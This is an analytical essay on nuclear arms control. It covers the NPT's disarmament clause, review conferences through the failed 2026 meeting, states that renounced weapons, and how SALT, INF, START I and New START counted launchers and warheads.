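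Countries without weapons asked for much more. According to *NPT@50*, from the Indian defence research institute IDSA, India wanted the nuclear powers to reduce and eventually eliminate their arsenals after China's first nuclear test in 1964. It also wanted protection for states without weapons, and safeguards that would not obstruct their nuclear industries. American documents in the National Security Archive's *The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Mexican Amendments* record a "fear of being frozen indefinitely into second class status".

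In September 1967 Mexico proposed an article under which the nuclear powers would negotiate in good faith towards goals that included ending all nuclear tests, ending weapons production and eliminating stockpiles. The superpowers accepted the promise to negotiate in good faith and extended it to every member, but left out the list of goals. Most of those goals appear only in the preamble. American negotiators wanted the treaty to place some obligation on the nuclear powers so that it would look more balanced, and the promise to negotiate required little of them.

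The superpowers' case for a vague clause was self-interested but had some merit. They did not agree to eliminate any nuclear missiles until the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987. If the ban on new nuclear states had depended on agreed cuts, it might have been delayed almost twenty years, and several more countries could have built weapons in the meantime. But the vague clause meant that if the nuclear powers did nothing, countries that had already given up nuclear weapons could only complain or leave the treaty.

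### Attempts to strengthen it

The treaty took effect in March 1970. Over the next ten years the Soviet stockpile more than doubled, which broke no limit in Article VI because the article sets no numerical one. Members began holding a conference every five years to review how the treaty was working. According to the disarmament group Reaching Critical Will, many states without nuclear weapons complained at the early conferences that most of the attention went to their obligations and little to those of the nuclear powers.

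The non-nuclear states had one real opportunity to bargain. Under Article X, after twenty-five years a majority of members would decide whether to extend the treaty indefinitely or for fixed periods. A fixed period would have forced the nuclear powers to ask for renewal again. On 11 May 1995 the members extended the treaty indefinitely. In return, the non-nuclear states received promises, including a treaty banning all nuclear tests by 1996, and a resolution calling for a zone free of weapons of mass destruction in the Middle East. The test ban treaty was ready on time but has never taken effect, and the Middle East zone still does not exist.

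A year later the International Court of Justice gave an opinion on nuclear weapons at the request of the UN General Assembly. The judges were unanimous that states must complete disarmament negotiations as well as conduct them, a point emphasised by Timerbaev, a Soviet diplomat who had helped to negotiate the NPT. This is a heavier duty than the treaty's wording, which is to "pursue" negotiations. Ford's *Interpreting Article VI of the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (2007) criticises the opinion as badly founded in law and useless for judging whether a state is complying. Ford was then a US official responsible for non-proliferation, so he had a government position to defend. But his objection has some merit, since a government can decide whether to negotiate but not whether its rivals will agree.

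The law professor Daniel Joyner disagreed with Ford in a debate hosted by the Carnegie Endowment (2011), arguing that non-proliferation, disarmament and peaceful nuclear energy are linked and presumptively equal in importance. Even a critical review of Joyner's book for the Arms Control Association accepts that Articles IV and VI entered the treaty once states without nuclear weapons joined the talks, which supports the idea of a bargain. But the drafters rejected every specific disarmament step, which supports Ford's view that Article VI demands little.

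The World Court's opinion was only advisory. In 2014 the Marshall Islands, where the United States had tested nuclear weapons, sought a binding judgment by suing all nine nuclear-armed states. Only the cases against the United Kingdom, India and Pakistan could proceed, because the other six had not accepted the court's jurisdiction. In 2016 the court dismissed all three because it found that no legal dispute had existed when the Marshall Islands sued, so it never ruled on whether any state had broken the duty to negotiate.

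The 2000 review conference came closest to specifying what Article VI requires. Members agreed on thirteen practical steps, and the five nuclear powers gave an "unequivocal undertaking" to eliminate their arsenals. The steps included bringing the test ban and START II into force, concluding START III, preserving the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty and starting talks on a ban on producing nuclear material for weapons. These were political commitments, so governments could drop them without their parliaments' approval. In 2002 the United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty and Russia abandoned START II. The two countries never concluded START III, and no ban on producing weapons material exists.

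After a failed conference in 2005, members adopted another action plan in 2010, the last on which they have all agreed. Godsberg welcomed the agreement in *NPT RevCon ends with a consensus Final Document* but noted that negotiators had watered down much of the language.

Review conferences work by consensus, so a single government can prevent an agreement. The United States did so in 2015 over a proposed conference on the Middle East zone, though the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Review Conference Outcome a Warning Sign* (2015) also blamed deep disagreement about the slow pace of disarmament. In 2022 Russia alone blocked the final text because it mentioned the Ukrainian nuclear power plant at Zaporizhzhia, which Russian forces had occupied. The Ploughshares Monitor's *2022 NPT Review Conference fails to deliver* (2022) found that the members had also been badly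 divided from the start.

### Why the 2026 conference failed

Diplomats from 130 states met in New York for four weeks in April and May 2026. On 22 May the conference president, Vietnam's UN ambassador Do Hung Viet, announced that there was no consensus and that he would not put forward the eight-page draft. He said no single state had blocked it and more than one section had caused difficulties, but he singled out a paragraph stating that "Iran can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons".

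Diplomats told Flatoff and Kimball that the United States had insisted on naming Iran. Iran rejected this and also objected that the draft no longer condemned American and Israeli attacks on safeguarded Iranian nuclear facilities. The United States in turn accused Iran of keeping inspectors out of the bombed facilities, according to Outlook India's *UN Nuclear Treaty Conference Ends Without Consensus Amid US-Iran Clash*.

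Analysts disagree about how much else was wrong. Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, sees a deadlock over one regional issue, as in 2015 and 2022, and concludes that these conferences should not focus on such issues. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) also blames the five nuclear powers for refusing to talk seriously about disarmament. The Iranian paragraph seems to have been enough to prevent agreement on the text, but the text had already lost most of its content on disarmament. Flatoff and Kimball report that the five, despite their own quarrels, worked together to remove specific commitments to reduce the number and importance of their weapons. Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026) reports that the text also lost a direct call for the United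 States and Russia to start talks on a successor to New START.

In its place the final draft recommended "constructive dialogue", which "could facilitate future arms control discussions". So even a successful conference would have added very little to Article VI. As Kimball (2026) points out in *Cracks in the Foundation of the NPT*, members would have reaffirmed the decisions of 1995, 2000 and 2010. They would also have gained the right to discuss the nuclear powers' national reports face to face at the next conference, in 2031.

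The speeches in New York showed how easily a government can claim to be obeying Article VI. The American delegate criticised China's build-up and said the United States had proposed talks among several nuclear powers. China's delegate rejected the proposal as an attempt by the country with the largest arsenal to pass its responsibility to others (by current estimates Russia's arsenal is slightly larger). Russia and China regretted that the United States had not pursued a replacement for New START, and urged it to consider Russia's offer to observe the old limits for another year. Each country could cite a proposal that another had turned down, and no court or inspector has the authority to decide which of them was acting in good faith.

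Viet called the third failure in a row "disastrous for this regime", but it had no legal effect. Members without nuclear weapons are still forbidden to acquire them and must accept safeguards, whatever happens at a review conference.

### States that gave up weapons or programmes

In 1960 John F. Kennedy expected some twenty nuclear powers by the mid-1970s (Carnegie Endowment, 2005), but there are only nine today. Knox and Squassoni (2021) write that most observers give the NPT the main credit for halting the spread. Predictions are a poor baseline for judging the treaty, though, because Kennedy may have overestimated how many countries wanted the bomb. In *The NPT & the sources of nuclear restraint*, Potter (2010) similarly complains that more recent forecasters of rapid proliferation often ignored the research on why countries had given up weapons in the past.

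By Carnegie's count, more countries had abandoned nuclear weapons programmes since 1970 than had started them, and four had given up actual weapons. Of those four, only South Africa had built its own. F. W. de Klerk's government dismantled about half a dozen weapons around 1990, South Africa joined the NPT in July 1991, and de Klerk revealed in 1993 that the weapons had existed. The treaty did not compel the dismantling, which came first. The weapons had lost most of their purpose because Cuban troops were leaving neighbouring Angola, the Soviet threat was fading and white rule was ending. But South Africa also wanted to end its isolation. Joining the treaty would help, and under Article IX it could join only if it had no nuclear weapons.

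Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan inherited nuclear weapons when the Soviet Union broke up. Ukraine had about 1,900 strategic warheads, Kazakhstan roughly 1,400 and Belarus about 80, though Moscow kept control of the launch codes. In May 1992 the three countries, Russia and the United States signed the Lisbon Protocol. All four Soviet successors became parties to START I, and the three promised to join the NPT as soon as possible as states without nuclear weapons. Russia alone took over the Soviet Union's position as a nuclear-weapon state.

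Ukraine hesitated for more than two years. Its parliament attached conditions, and the government held out for security assurances and for reactor fuel in exchange for the uranium in the warheads. Ukraine joined the NPT on 5 December 1994, the day it received the assurances and START I took effect. By the end of 1996 all the warheads from the three countries were in Russia. The NPT mattered because it already offered the three a legal status to accept, and an agency was ready to inspect them. The treaty alone probably would not have persuaded Ukraine, which bargained hard over money and security. Russia has since broken the assurances by annexing Crimea in 2014 and invading the rest of Ukraine in 2022.

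Several countries stopped before they had a weapon. Argentina and Brazil ended their programmes around 1990 and joined the treaty several years later. South Korea ratified it in 1975 under strong American pressure to end its weapons programme. Iraq and Libya were already members when they ran secret programmes. Inspectors uncovered the extent of Iraq's only after the Gulf War of 1991, and Libya gave its programme up in 2003 after negotiating with the United States and Britain. Membership clearly did not stop determined governments from trying. But *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, points out that no country has succeeded in producing nuclear weapons while subject to the treaty and its safeguards. North Korea, the only member to have withdrawn, tested its first weapon after leaving.

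### Measuring the treaty's effect

In *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016), Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu reviewed 13 statistical studies. Six found that NPT members were less likely to pursue or acquire nuclear weapons. The other seven found mixed results or no significant relationship. Few countries have sought nuclear weapons, and their programmes are secret, so reclassifying one or two countries can change a study's result.

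A deeper problem is that governments choose whether to join, as CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* explains in detail. A country that never wanted nuclear weapons loses nothing by signing, and it gains access to nuclear technology. If most members were like that, members would have fewer weapons programmes than non-members even if the treaty had no effect. Other governments may have wanted the bomb but signed under pressure from their allies, or inherited the treaty from predecessors who had no such ambitions. The treaty could restrain these governments, but they have every reason to pretend that they never wanted weapons, so researchers cannot easily tell them apart from countries that never did.

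Fuhrmann and Lupu tried to deal with this by matching. For each country in each year, they estimated how likely it was to have ratified the treaty, given what they knew about it. They then compared members with non-members that were similar in this likelihood and in other respects. For a country that faced security threats and could afford a weapons programme, they estimated a 6.65 percent chance of pursuing nuclear weapons in a given year outside the treaty and 1.14 percent inside it. If these risks stayed constant and each year were independent, the chance over a decade would be about 50 percent outside the treaty and 11 percent inside.

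This is a large effect, and it comes from the best statistical study available. But matching can correct only for differences that researchers can measure, and they cannot measure a leader's private wish for a bomb. Fuhrmann and Lupu calculated that such a hidden factor would have to be very strong to reverse their finding. The CSIS analysis accepts this but concludes that the question may never have a firm statistical answer. Comparing members with non-members is also difficult because nearly every country has now joined, and the few that stayed out include India, Pakistan and Israel, which did so at least partly to keep the option of building weapons.

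Kaplow's *Signing Away the Bomb* (2022) gives some evidence that selection is not the whole explanation. Using Australian and Swiss archives and data on treaty membership, Kaplow argues that governments were reluctant to give up the nuclear option unless they expected others to do the same, and that signs the treaty was working made them more willing to join. If he is right, some members had a real interest in nuclear weapons but gave up the option because the treaty restrained their neighbours. Comparing individual members with non-members would miss this effect, because countries outside the treaty also benefit when their neighbours stay non-nuclear. The statistics could therefore understate the treaty's effect as well as overstate it.

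The case histories suggest that the treaty had a smaller effect than Fuhrmann and Lupu estimate, because so many countries decided to stop pursuing nuclear weapons before they joined. Even if the treaty had only recorded those decisions, it would have been useful, because after a country joined, a later government that changed its mind had to deceive inspectors or announce its withdrawal.

### India, Pakistan and Israel

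India, Israel and Pakistan, three of today's nuclear-armed countries, never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. According to the IAEA record of the UN General Assembly's vote on the treaty in June 1968, India abstained, as did France and Brazil. Israel and Pakistan voted in favour but did not sign.

India publicly objected that the treaty was unequal. American documents in the National Security Archive's *The Impulse towards a Safer World* describe another reason, given in private. Prime Minister Indira Gandhi saw no alternative to keeping the nuclear option, with China on one border and Pakistan on another. These are American reports of her thinking, but they fit India's first nuclear explosion in 1974 and its open weapons tests in 1998. Pakistan, which had refused to join the treaty unless India did, tested its own weapons a few weeks later. Israel has never confirmed that it has nuclear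 weapons, though every independent estimate assumes that it does.

A stricter Article VI probably would not have stopped any of them from acquiring nuclear weapons. A firm duty on the superpowers to disarm would have answered India's complaint about equality, but it would not have immediately eased India's security concerns about China or Pakistan. The 1967 cut-off makes it almost impossible to bring the three in now, because either they would have to disarm first or all five nuclear powers recognized by the treaty would have to agree to amend it.

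The other members could at least deny them supplies, since Article III forbids exports of nuclear material and equipment to countries without weapons unless safeguards apply. India counts as such a country under the treaty. In 2008, after American lobbying, the main exporting countries dropped a stricter rule of their own and allowed sales to India's civilian reactors under safeguards. India kept its weapons and a separate military programme. It obtained much of what Article IV offers to members without accepting Article II.

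### A prohibition treaty with equal duties

By 2015 most of the world's governments had lost patience with Article VI. Common Dreams (2015) reported that 107 states had endorsed the Humanitarian Pledge, a promise to work for a legal ban on nuclear weapons. Some campaigners wanted negotiations to start at once, without the nuclear-armed states if necessary. All nine nuclear-armed states boycotted the negotiations that followed, but 122 countries voted in July 2017 to adopt the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which took effect in January 2021.

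The prohibition treaty gives no group of states special rights and has no cut-off date. No member may develop, test, make, possess, use or threaten to use nuclear weapons, or allow another country to station them on its territory. A nuclear-armed state may join either by disarming first or by accepting a fixed timetable for destroying its arsenal under verification. In 2022 the members set a ten-year limit for that destruction. They have not yet chosen an organisation to verify it, and have had little need to because no member has nuclear weapons.

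More than 70 states have joined the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, but no nuclear-armed state has signed or joined it. No NATO member has joined either, since the alliance relies on American nuclear protection. Rodriguez (2019), in *Will the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons affect nuclear deproliferation*, asks whether the treaty's legal force could reduce arsenals, either because nuclear-armed states ratify it or because it stops its supporters from building weapons. The first has not happened, and the second adds little because nearly all of the treaty's members had already renounced nuclear weapons under the NPT. Supporters hope the ban will gradually make nuclear weapons less respectable and harder for democratic governments to defend.

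The superpowers belong to the NPT, which imposes unequal duties, and have so far rejected the treaty that imposes equal ones. They might well have rejected equal duties in 1968 too. But their membership in the NPT did not limit their warheads, so any limits had to come from the treaties they negotiated with each other.

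## What the bilateral treaties counted

When Washington and Moscow first limited their strategic forces, in 1972, they counted missile launchers, which satellites could see. Later treaties added bombers and then warheads. START I assigned a fixed number of warheads to each type of missile, and New START counted the warheads actually on the missiles. No treaty between the two countries counted warheads in storage.

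### The launcher freeze of 1972

The SALT I Interim Agreement held the American and Soviet missile forces at roughly their 1972 size for five years. Article I prohibited new fixed launchers for land-based intercontinental missiles after 1 July 1972. The treaty text, in the Federation of American Scientists' *Interim Agreement* (1972), does not give the number of silos on each side, but the Arms Control Association's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I)* lists 1,054 for the United States and 1,618 for the Soviet Union. A protocol allowed the United States to go from 656 to 710 submarine missile tubes and the Soviet Union from 740 to 950, but only if each scrapped one older launcher for every tube it added.

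The Soviet Union therefore had the higher limits, but the agreement did not cover bombers or warheads, and the United States was ahead in both. Norris, Arkin and Cochran's *US-USSR Strategic Offensive Nuclear Forces 1946-1987* lists 457 American bombers and 157 Soviet ones in 1972. American negotiators had wanted to ban land-based missiles on mobile launchers, but dropped the demand to get an agreement.

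The two sides defined an intercontinental missile as one whose range exceeded the shortest distance between the north-eastern border of the continental United States and the north-western border of the continental Soviet Union. A Soviet missile that could reach Paris but not the United States therefore did not count.

Under Article IV, both governments could modernise and replace their missiles, and this is how warheads multiplied during the freeze. In the late 1960s each American Minuteman missile had a single warhead. By July 1975 the US Air Force had installed 550 Minuteman IIIs, each able to carry three warheads. The number of American silos was still 1,054: 550 for the Minuteman III, 450 for the Minuteman II and 54 for the older Titan II. But the number of warheads in them had risen from 1,044 to 2,144. (Both totals leave out ten Minuteman IIs that carried radio transmitters for sending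 launch orders.)

Warheads on submarines increased even faster. In 1970 the US Navy had 656 missile tubes and one warhead for each. In 1979 it had 5,088 warheads for the same number of tubes, nearly eight per tube.

The table adds land-based and submarine missiles together, using the year-end estimates of Norris and colleagues.

| | 1969 | 1972 | 1979 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US missile launchers | 1,710 | 1,710 | 1,710 |
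| Warheads on US missiles | 1,700 | 4,028 | 7,232 |
| Soviet missile launchers | 1,274 | 2,050 | 2,391 |
| Warheads on Soviet missiles | 1,247 | 2,005 | 6,003 |

The Soviet launcher total still rose after 1972 because the Soviet Union could finish submarines it was already building and exchange old silos for new submarine launch tubes.

Norris and colleagues also compiled the Pentagon's own figures from its annual reports. According to these, the United States had 5,700 strategic warheads, including bomber weapons, in mid-1972 and 9,200 in January 1979, an increase of 61 percent. The Soviet total doubled, from 2,500 to 5,000. The estimates by Norris and colleagues show the same trend but are higher, at 10,832 American and 5,516 Soviet warheads at the end of 1978. They credited American bombers with more weapons, and they suspected that the Pentagon was keeping higher figures secret.

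The negotiators did try to restrict the growth indirectly by limiting the size of missiles, since a larger missile can carry more warheads. Neither side could convert a launcher for light missiles into one for heavy missiles, or enlarge a silo by more than 10 to 15 percent. But the Soviet delegation would not agree on a definition of a heavy missile. The United States could only announce its own, which covered any missile significantly larger in volume than the largest light missile then in service.

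The freeze probably had more effect on the Soviet Union than on the United States. A government that cannot add launchers has more reason to put more warheads on the ones it has, but the American dates give little evidence that the freeze led to the extra warheads. The United States had kept its launchers at 1,710 since 1967, and the first Minuteman III went on alert in August 1970, almost two years before the agreement. The Soviet Union, by contrast, had gone from 333 land-based intercontinental missiles in 1966 to 1,547 in 1972. That growth stopped, and the number fell to 1,398 by 1978. The Soviet Union began to put multiple warheads on its missiles in 1975, so the agreement may have diverted some of the build-up from launchers to warheads.

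The Pentagon's total for Soviet strategic warheads was still 2,500 in mid-1975, but estimates of the whole Soviet stockpile rise by more than 7,000 warheads between 1970 and 1975. If those estimates are even roughly right, most of the increase was in shorter-range or reserve weapons, and multiple warheads became important only later. SALT I did not restrict shorter-range weapons, reserve weapons or the number of warheads on each missile.

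### Missiles with several warheads

SALT II, signed in June 1979, was the first of these agreements to count bombers and to set separate limits for missiles with multiple warheads. According to the treaty text in the American Presidency Project's *United States-Soviet Union Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms*, each side could have 2,400 missile launchers and heavy bombers, falling to 2,250 from January 1981. Three smaller limits applied within that total. NTI lists them:

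- 820 launchers for land-based missiles with multiple warheads;
- 1,200 for those launchers plus submarine tubes for missiles with multiple warheads;
- 1,320 for all of the above plus bombers equipped with long-range cruise missiles.

(The second and third limits also included air-launched ballistic missiles with multiple warheads, but neither side had any.)

Satellite photographs of a silo don't show how many warheads the missile inside carries, so the negotiators counted launchers by type. Once either side had developed and tested a launcher for missiles with multiple warheads, every launcher of that type counted as holding such a missile, except those used for tests and training. A government therefore could not avoid the limit by claiming that some of its missiles carried only one warhead. The rule appears in an agreed statement attached to the treaty (Law Insider, *Agreed Statement*).

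But the treaty still counted launchers, regardless of how many warheads each missile carried. With three warheads each, as the Minuteman III could carry, the 820 permitted land-based missiles would have carried 2,460 in total. With ten each, the most that either country had tested on an intercontinental missile by May 1979, they would have carried 8,200 and still counted as 820 launchers.

When SALT II was signed, the United States had 1,046 launchers for missiles with multiple warheads and the Soviet Union had 704, according to agreed data reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists (1979). The limit was 1,200, so the Soviet Union could have added almost 500 more. SALT II also restricted long-range cruise missiles to 28 for each bomber equipped to carry them. The treaty never took effect, but its method of counting by type became the basis of START I.

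### Missiles destroyed without their warheads

The INF Treaty of 1987 abolished a class of missile. Under the treaty, the United States eliminated 846 missiles and the Soviet Union eliminated 1,846, according to the Atomic Archive's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty*. However, the protocol on elimination, published by the Federation of American Scientists, allowed each side to remove the nuclear device and guidance parts before a missile reached the destruction site. Inspectors from the other side could then watch crews destroy what was left.

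Both governments had good reasons to remove the devices beforehand. They contained secret designs and expensive nuclear material, and removing them kept them away from foreign inspectors. The treaty still achieved its purpose, because a warhead without a missile cannot reach a distant target. But it did not require either side to reduce its number of warheads, so the warheads from the abolished American ground-launched cruise missiles could still be in the stockpile in 2004.

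### Attributed warheads under START I

START I, signed in 1991, was the first of these treaties in force to set a ceiling on strategic warheads. Within seven years, each side had to have no more than 1,600 deployed missiles and bombers and no more than 6,000 warheads "attributed" to them. The number of warheads that counted towards the ceiling came from a simple formula:

accountable warheads = Σ (vehicles of a type × warheads attributed to each vehicle of that type)

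The total includes every type of deployed missile and bomber. For example, the Soviet Union could keep 154 heavy land-based missiles, each counted as ten warheads, which gives the treaty's limit of 1,540 warheads on heavy missiles. Within the overall limit of 6,000, the treaty also allowed at most 4,900 warheads on ballistic missiles and 1,100 on mobile land-based ones.

According to the articles in the US State Department's *START Treaty*, a data memorandum fixed the number of warheads attributed to each existing type of missile. A new type would be assigned the largest number of re-entry vehicles it had carried in any flight test. A re-entry vehicle is the casing that protects a single warhead as it falls back through the atmosphere.

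This gave both governments an incentive to test new missiles with few re-entry vehicles and add more later. To prevent this, the treaty said that if a missile simulated releasing a re-entry vehicle in a test, that counted as a real release. It also set a minimum warhead count for most new types, based on throw-weight, which is roughly the weight that a missile can send towards its targets. The minimum was 40 percent of the missile's throw-weight divided by the weight of the lightest re-entry vehicle tested on that type, rounded down. A missile with a throw-weight of 2,000 kilograms and re-entry vehicles of 150 kilograms would count as at least five warheads (800 ÷ 150 = 5.3), even if its owner had tested it with only one.

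Neither side was allowed to deploy a missile with more re-entry vehicles than the treaty attributed to its type, and inspectors had the right to check. The missiles could therefore carry fewer warheads in total than the treaty counted, but not more unless one side cheated.

A government could keep its missiles and still meet the ceiling by removing some of their warheads, which lowered the number attributed to each missile. Specialists call this downloading. Because the warheads could later be put back, START I limited each side's downloading to 1,250 warheads in total. To lower the number attributed to a Minuteman III, the United States had to destroy the platform that held the old re-entry vehicles and fit a new one. It also could not put Minuteman IIIs with different attributed numbers at the same base. For other missiles, the owner had to replace the platform only if it removed more than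 two warheads.

None of these rules covered warheads after they were removed. Article VII covered eliminating missiles, launchers and bombers, but had no procedure for destroying warheads. A government could store them and still comply fully, as the United States did in the 1990s.

### The bomber discount

Under START I, bombers usually counted for fewer weapons than they could carry. An American bomber equipped for long-range nuclear cruise missiles counted as ten warheads, although the treaty let it carry up to twenty. Its Soviet equivalent counted as eight and could carry sixteen. These lower counts applied to the first 150 American and 180 Soviet bombers of this kind, and any others counted at their full load. Bombers with other nuclear weapons, such as gravity bombs, counted as one warhead each.

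New START was even more generous, with its count of one warhead for every deployed bomber.

The current American fleet shows the effect. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, an advocacy group in Washington, lists 20 B-2 bombers, which can carry 16 bombs each, and 46 B-52s, which can carry up to 20 cruise missiles each.

| | Each B-2 | Each B-52 | Whole fleet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most it could carry | 16 | 20 | 1,240 |
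| Counted under START I rules | 1 | 10 | 480 |
| Counted under New START rules | 1 | 1 | 66 |
| Normally on board | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The New START total on a normal day would be nearer 50, because some of these aircraft are usually in maintenance or otherwise not deployed. About 300 bomber weapons are also stored at the bases. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*, an analysis of New START's expiry, puts the number available for the bombers at up to 800, including those in central storage. So one fleet could reasonably be counted as having anything from zero to 1,240 weapons.

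The usual justification for the discount is that bombers are poorly suited to a surprise attack. They take hours to reach their targets, their commanders can recall them, and they have to get past air defences. American bombers have not been on alert with nuclear weapons aboard since 1992, so New START's rule of one warhead per bomber normally overstates the number they are carrying. But within days or weeks, the same bombers could be carrying far more than one each.

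The New Paradigms Forum's *The "New START" Agreement*, on Christopher Ford's website, used the bomber rule to dispute claims that the treaty would cut warheads by a third. The Moscow Treaty had allowed each side between 1,700 and 2,200 deployed warheads. A country already at 1,700 would have to remove only 150, or less than nine percent, to reach New START's limit of 1,550, and under the bomber rule it might not have to remove any. If 300 of its 1,700 warheads were weapons for 50 bombers, New START would count each bomber as one warhead, for a total of 1,450 including the 1,400 warheads on missiles. The country could then add 100 warheads and still comply.

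The American reductions were modest but real. Between February 2011 and the last data exchange, the United States cut its deployed missiles and bombers by 220 and the warheads attributed to them by 381, according to *United States nuclear weapons, 2024* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2024). Each bomber counted as one warhead, so bombers could account for at most 220 of the 381, and at least 160 must have come off missiles.

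### Counting what the missiles carried

For missiles, New START dropped attribution altogether. Under Article III of the text in NTI's *New START Treaty*, the number of warheads was the number of re-entry vehicles actually on deployed missiles. The treaty set three ceilings for each side:

- 1,550 warheads on deployed missiles, including one for each deployed bomber;
- 700 deployed missiles and bombers;
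- 800 launchers and bombers, deployed or not.

American submarines show how the three ceilings worked together. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* describes 14 submarines with 20 usable tubes each. All 280 counted towards the limit of 800. With two submarines in overhaul, only the 240 tubes on the other 12 counted towards the limit of 700. The missiles in those tubes carried about 1,000 warheads, or just over four each. The two submarines being overhauled did not add to the warhead count.

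The Federation of American Scientists says the ceiling of 800 was meant to stop either side from quickly expanding its deployed force with spare launchers. The treaty set no overall limit on spare missiles, but the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance* points out that spare missiles matter less when there are few extra launchers to fire them from. The two sides also agreed to ban systems for rapidly reloading a launcher.

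New START counted warheads more accurately than START I but gave less information about how many a force could carry. If a government took two warheads off a three-warhead missile, the New START count fell by two immediately, though the missile could still have room for three. Under START I, the missile would still have counted as three unless the government downloaded that missile type under the treaty's restrictive rules. Counting the present load rewards governments for removing warheads, but it may also make the reductions easier to reverse.

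The United States and Russia both kept reserve warheads, which New START did not count, and could load them onto deployed missiles. About half of the 400 deployed American Minuteman IIIs could go back to three warheads each, raising the total on that force from 400 to about 800. The Federation of American Scientists calculates that filling every American submarine missile would add 800 to 900 warheads, but thinks 400 to 500 is more realistic because planners also want some lightly loaded missiles for smaller attacks. Russia could add roughly 400 warheads to its land-based missiles and 200 to 300 to its submarines.

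### What lay outside the limits in 2026

A second formula gives the number of usable warheads that a treaty leaves unregulated:

unregulated warheads = military stockpile − deployed warheads that the treaty covers

None of these treaties required either side to declare its total stockpile, so that number has to come from official figures or independent estimates. The table applies the formula to New START's last weeks, using the Federation of American Scientists' estimates in *United States Nuclear Weapons 2026* and the Russian survey by Kristensen and colleagues.

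| Early 2026 | United States | Russia |
|---|---|---|
| Military stockpile | 3,700 | 4,400 |
| On ballistic missiles (covered) | about 1,370 | 1,596 |
| Stored at bomber bases | 300 | 200 |
| Tactical bombs at European bases | about 100 | 0 |
| Reserve | 1,930 | 2,604 |
| New START ceiling as share of stockpile | 42% | 35% |

For the United States, the treaty covered about 1,420 warheads, including one for each deployed bomber. The other 2,280, or 62 percent of the stockpile, were unregulated: the 1,930 in reserve, the 100 bombs in Europe and about 250 of the 300 weapons at bomber bases.

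For Russia, subtracting the warheads on missiles leaves 2,804, or 64 percent. The true remainder is slightly lower, because each deployed Russian bomber also counted as one warhead. The Russian reserve consists of 1,794 non-strategic warheads and 810 strategic ones. The American remainder is mainly a hedge for long-range forces, while the Russian one consists mainly of weapons for use nearer home. A ceiling on all warheads would therefore have required the United States to give up some of its ability to put warheads back on missiles, and Russia to give up some of the tactical weapons that no treaty had ever limited.

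The estimate of Russian non-strategic warheads could be off by several hundred in either direction without changing the conclusion. If Russia had only 1,000, the low end of the American government's range, the ceiling of 1,550 would still equal just 43 percent of Russia's stockpile.

The treaty also does not cover retired warheads. If they are included, its ceiling of 1,550 equals 31 percent of American warheads and 29 percent of Russian ones.

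The United States also keeps parts from dismantled weapons, including about 20,000 plutonium cores at Pantex and possibly up to 4,000 secondaries, the second stage of a thermonuclear weapon, at the Y-12 plant in Tennessee, according to Kristensen and colleagues. It would need working factories to turn these parts back into warheads, so expanding the arsenal this way would be much slower than using the reserve. But the parts represent far more potential warheads than the current stockpile, and no strategic arms treaty limited them.

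### The case for counting deployed weapons

The main argument for this choice is that deployed long-range weapons are the most immediate danger. Russian strategic missiles in silos and on submarines are ready to launch within minutes, while Russia is thought to keep its non-strategic warheads in central storage, away from their launchers. A government that fears a surprise attack has good reason to start by limiting the missiles on alert, particularly if it can check them but not the contents of a bunker.

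Reserve warheads also take time to deploy. Kristensen and colleagues estimate that Russia could arm its bombers within hours or days, but would need months to load its submarines fully and several years to change the warheads on all its land-based missiles. The United States faces similar delays. A rival would probably notice a large deployment and could respond. For missiles, then, a limit on deployed warheads gives real protection even when the reserve is large.

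The argument is much weaker for bombers, which can take on weapons faster than any other part of the force, yet New START discounted them the most. The argument also depends on who is at risk, because Washington and Moscow chose the definition of "strategic" that mattered most to each other. An American city is safer from a Russian tactical warhead than from an intercontinental missile, but a city in Poland or Ukraine is within range of both. Russia has fired conventional versions of several nuclear-capable missiles, including the Iskander and the Kalibr, at Ukraine.

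Defenders can also say that the treaties reduced the deployed weapons they counted. START I lowered the ceiling on attributed warheads to 9,150 after three years, 7,950 after five and 6,000 after seven. The preamble to New START records that the parties achieved the planned reductions. NTI's *The End of New START* goes further and says the series of treaties "facilitated reductions" in the world's whole stockpile since the mid-1980s.

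In the START I years, the United States moved many of the warheads it took off its missiles into reserve. As a result, the number of warheads the treaty counted fell while the total American stockpile barely changed.

Under New START, the US stockpile shrank both in warheads the treaty counted and in those it did not. The United States had about 1,800 accountable warheads in February 2011 and 1,419 in March 2023, a fall of 21 percent. Subtracting these from the official stockpile figures nearest in date leaves about 3,270 uncounted warheads in September 2010 and 2,330 in September 2023, a fall of 29 percent. The dates do not match exactly, but the uncounted warheads declined at least as fast as the counted ones.

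In late 2020 the first Trump administration proposed a wider limit, offering a short extension of New START if Russia accepted a freeze on warheads and new verification measures. Russia rejected the conditions, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Early in 2021 the Biden administration and Moscow agreed to extend the treaty for five years with the same units of account.

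## How high the ceilings were set, and why

Once negotiators have agreed what to count, the ceiling determines how many weapons each side has to give up. SALT I did not require the United States to give up any missile launchers. According to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Arms Control in the Cold War* (2009), the American goal was to slow and eventually stop the increase in weapons. The American theory of arms control, which dates from around 1960, gave American negotiators little reason to seek reductions.

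### What arms control was for

In *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961), Thomas Schelling, an economist, and Morton Halperin, a political scientist, gave arms control three aims: to make war less likely, to limit the damage if it came, and to reduce the cost of preparing for it. These aims do not necessarily require fewer weapons. In *Reciprocal Measures for Arms Stabilization*, first published in 1960, Schelling (2005) called it an open question whether the rivals should negotiate for more, fewer or different arms. He added that the new approach could cost more than it saved.

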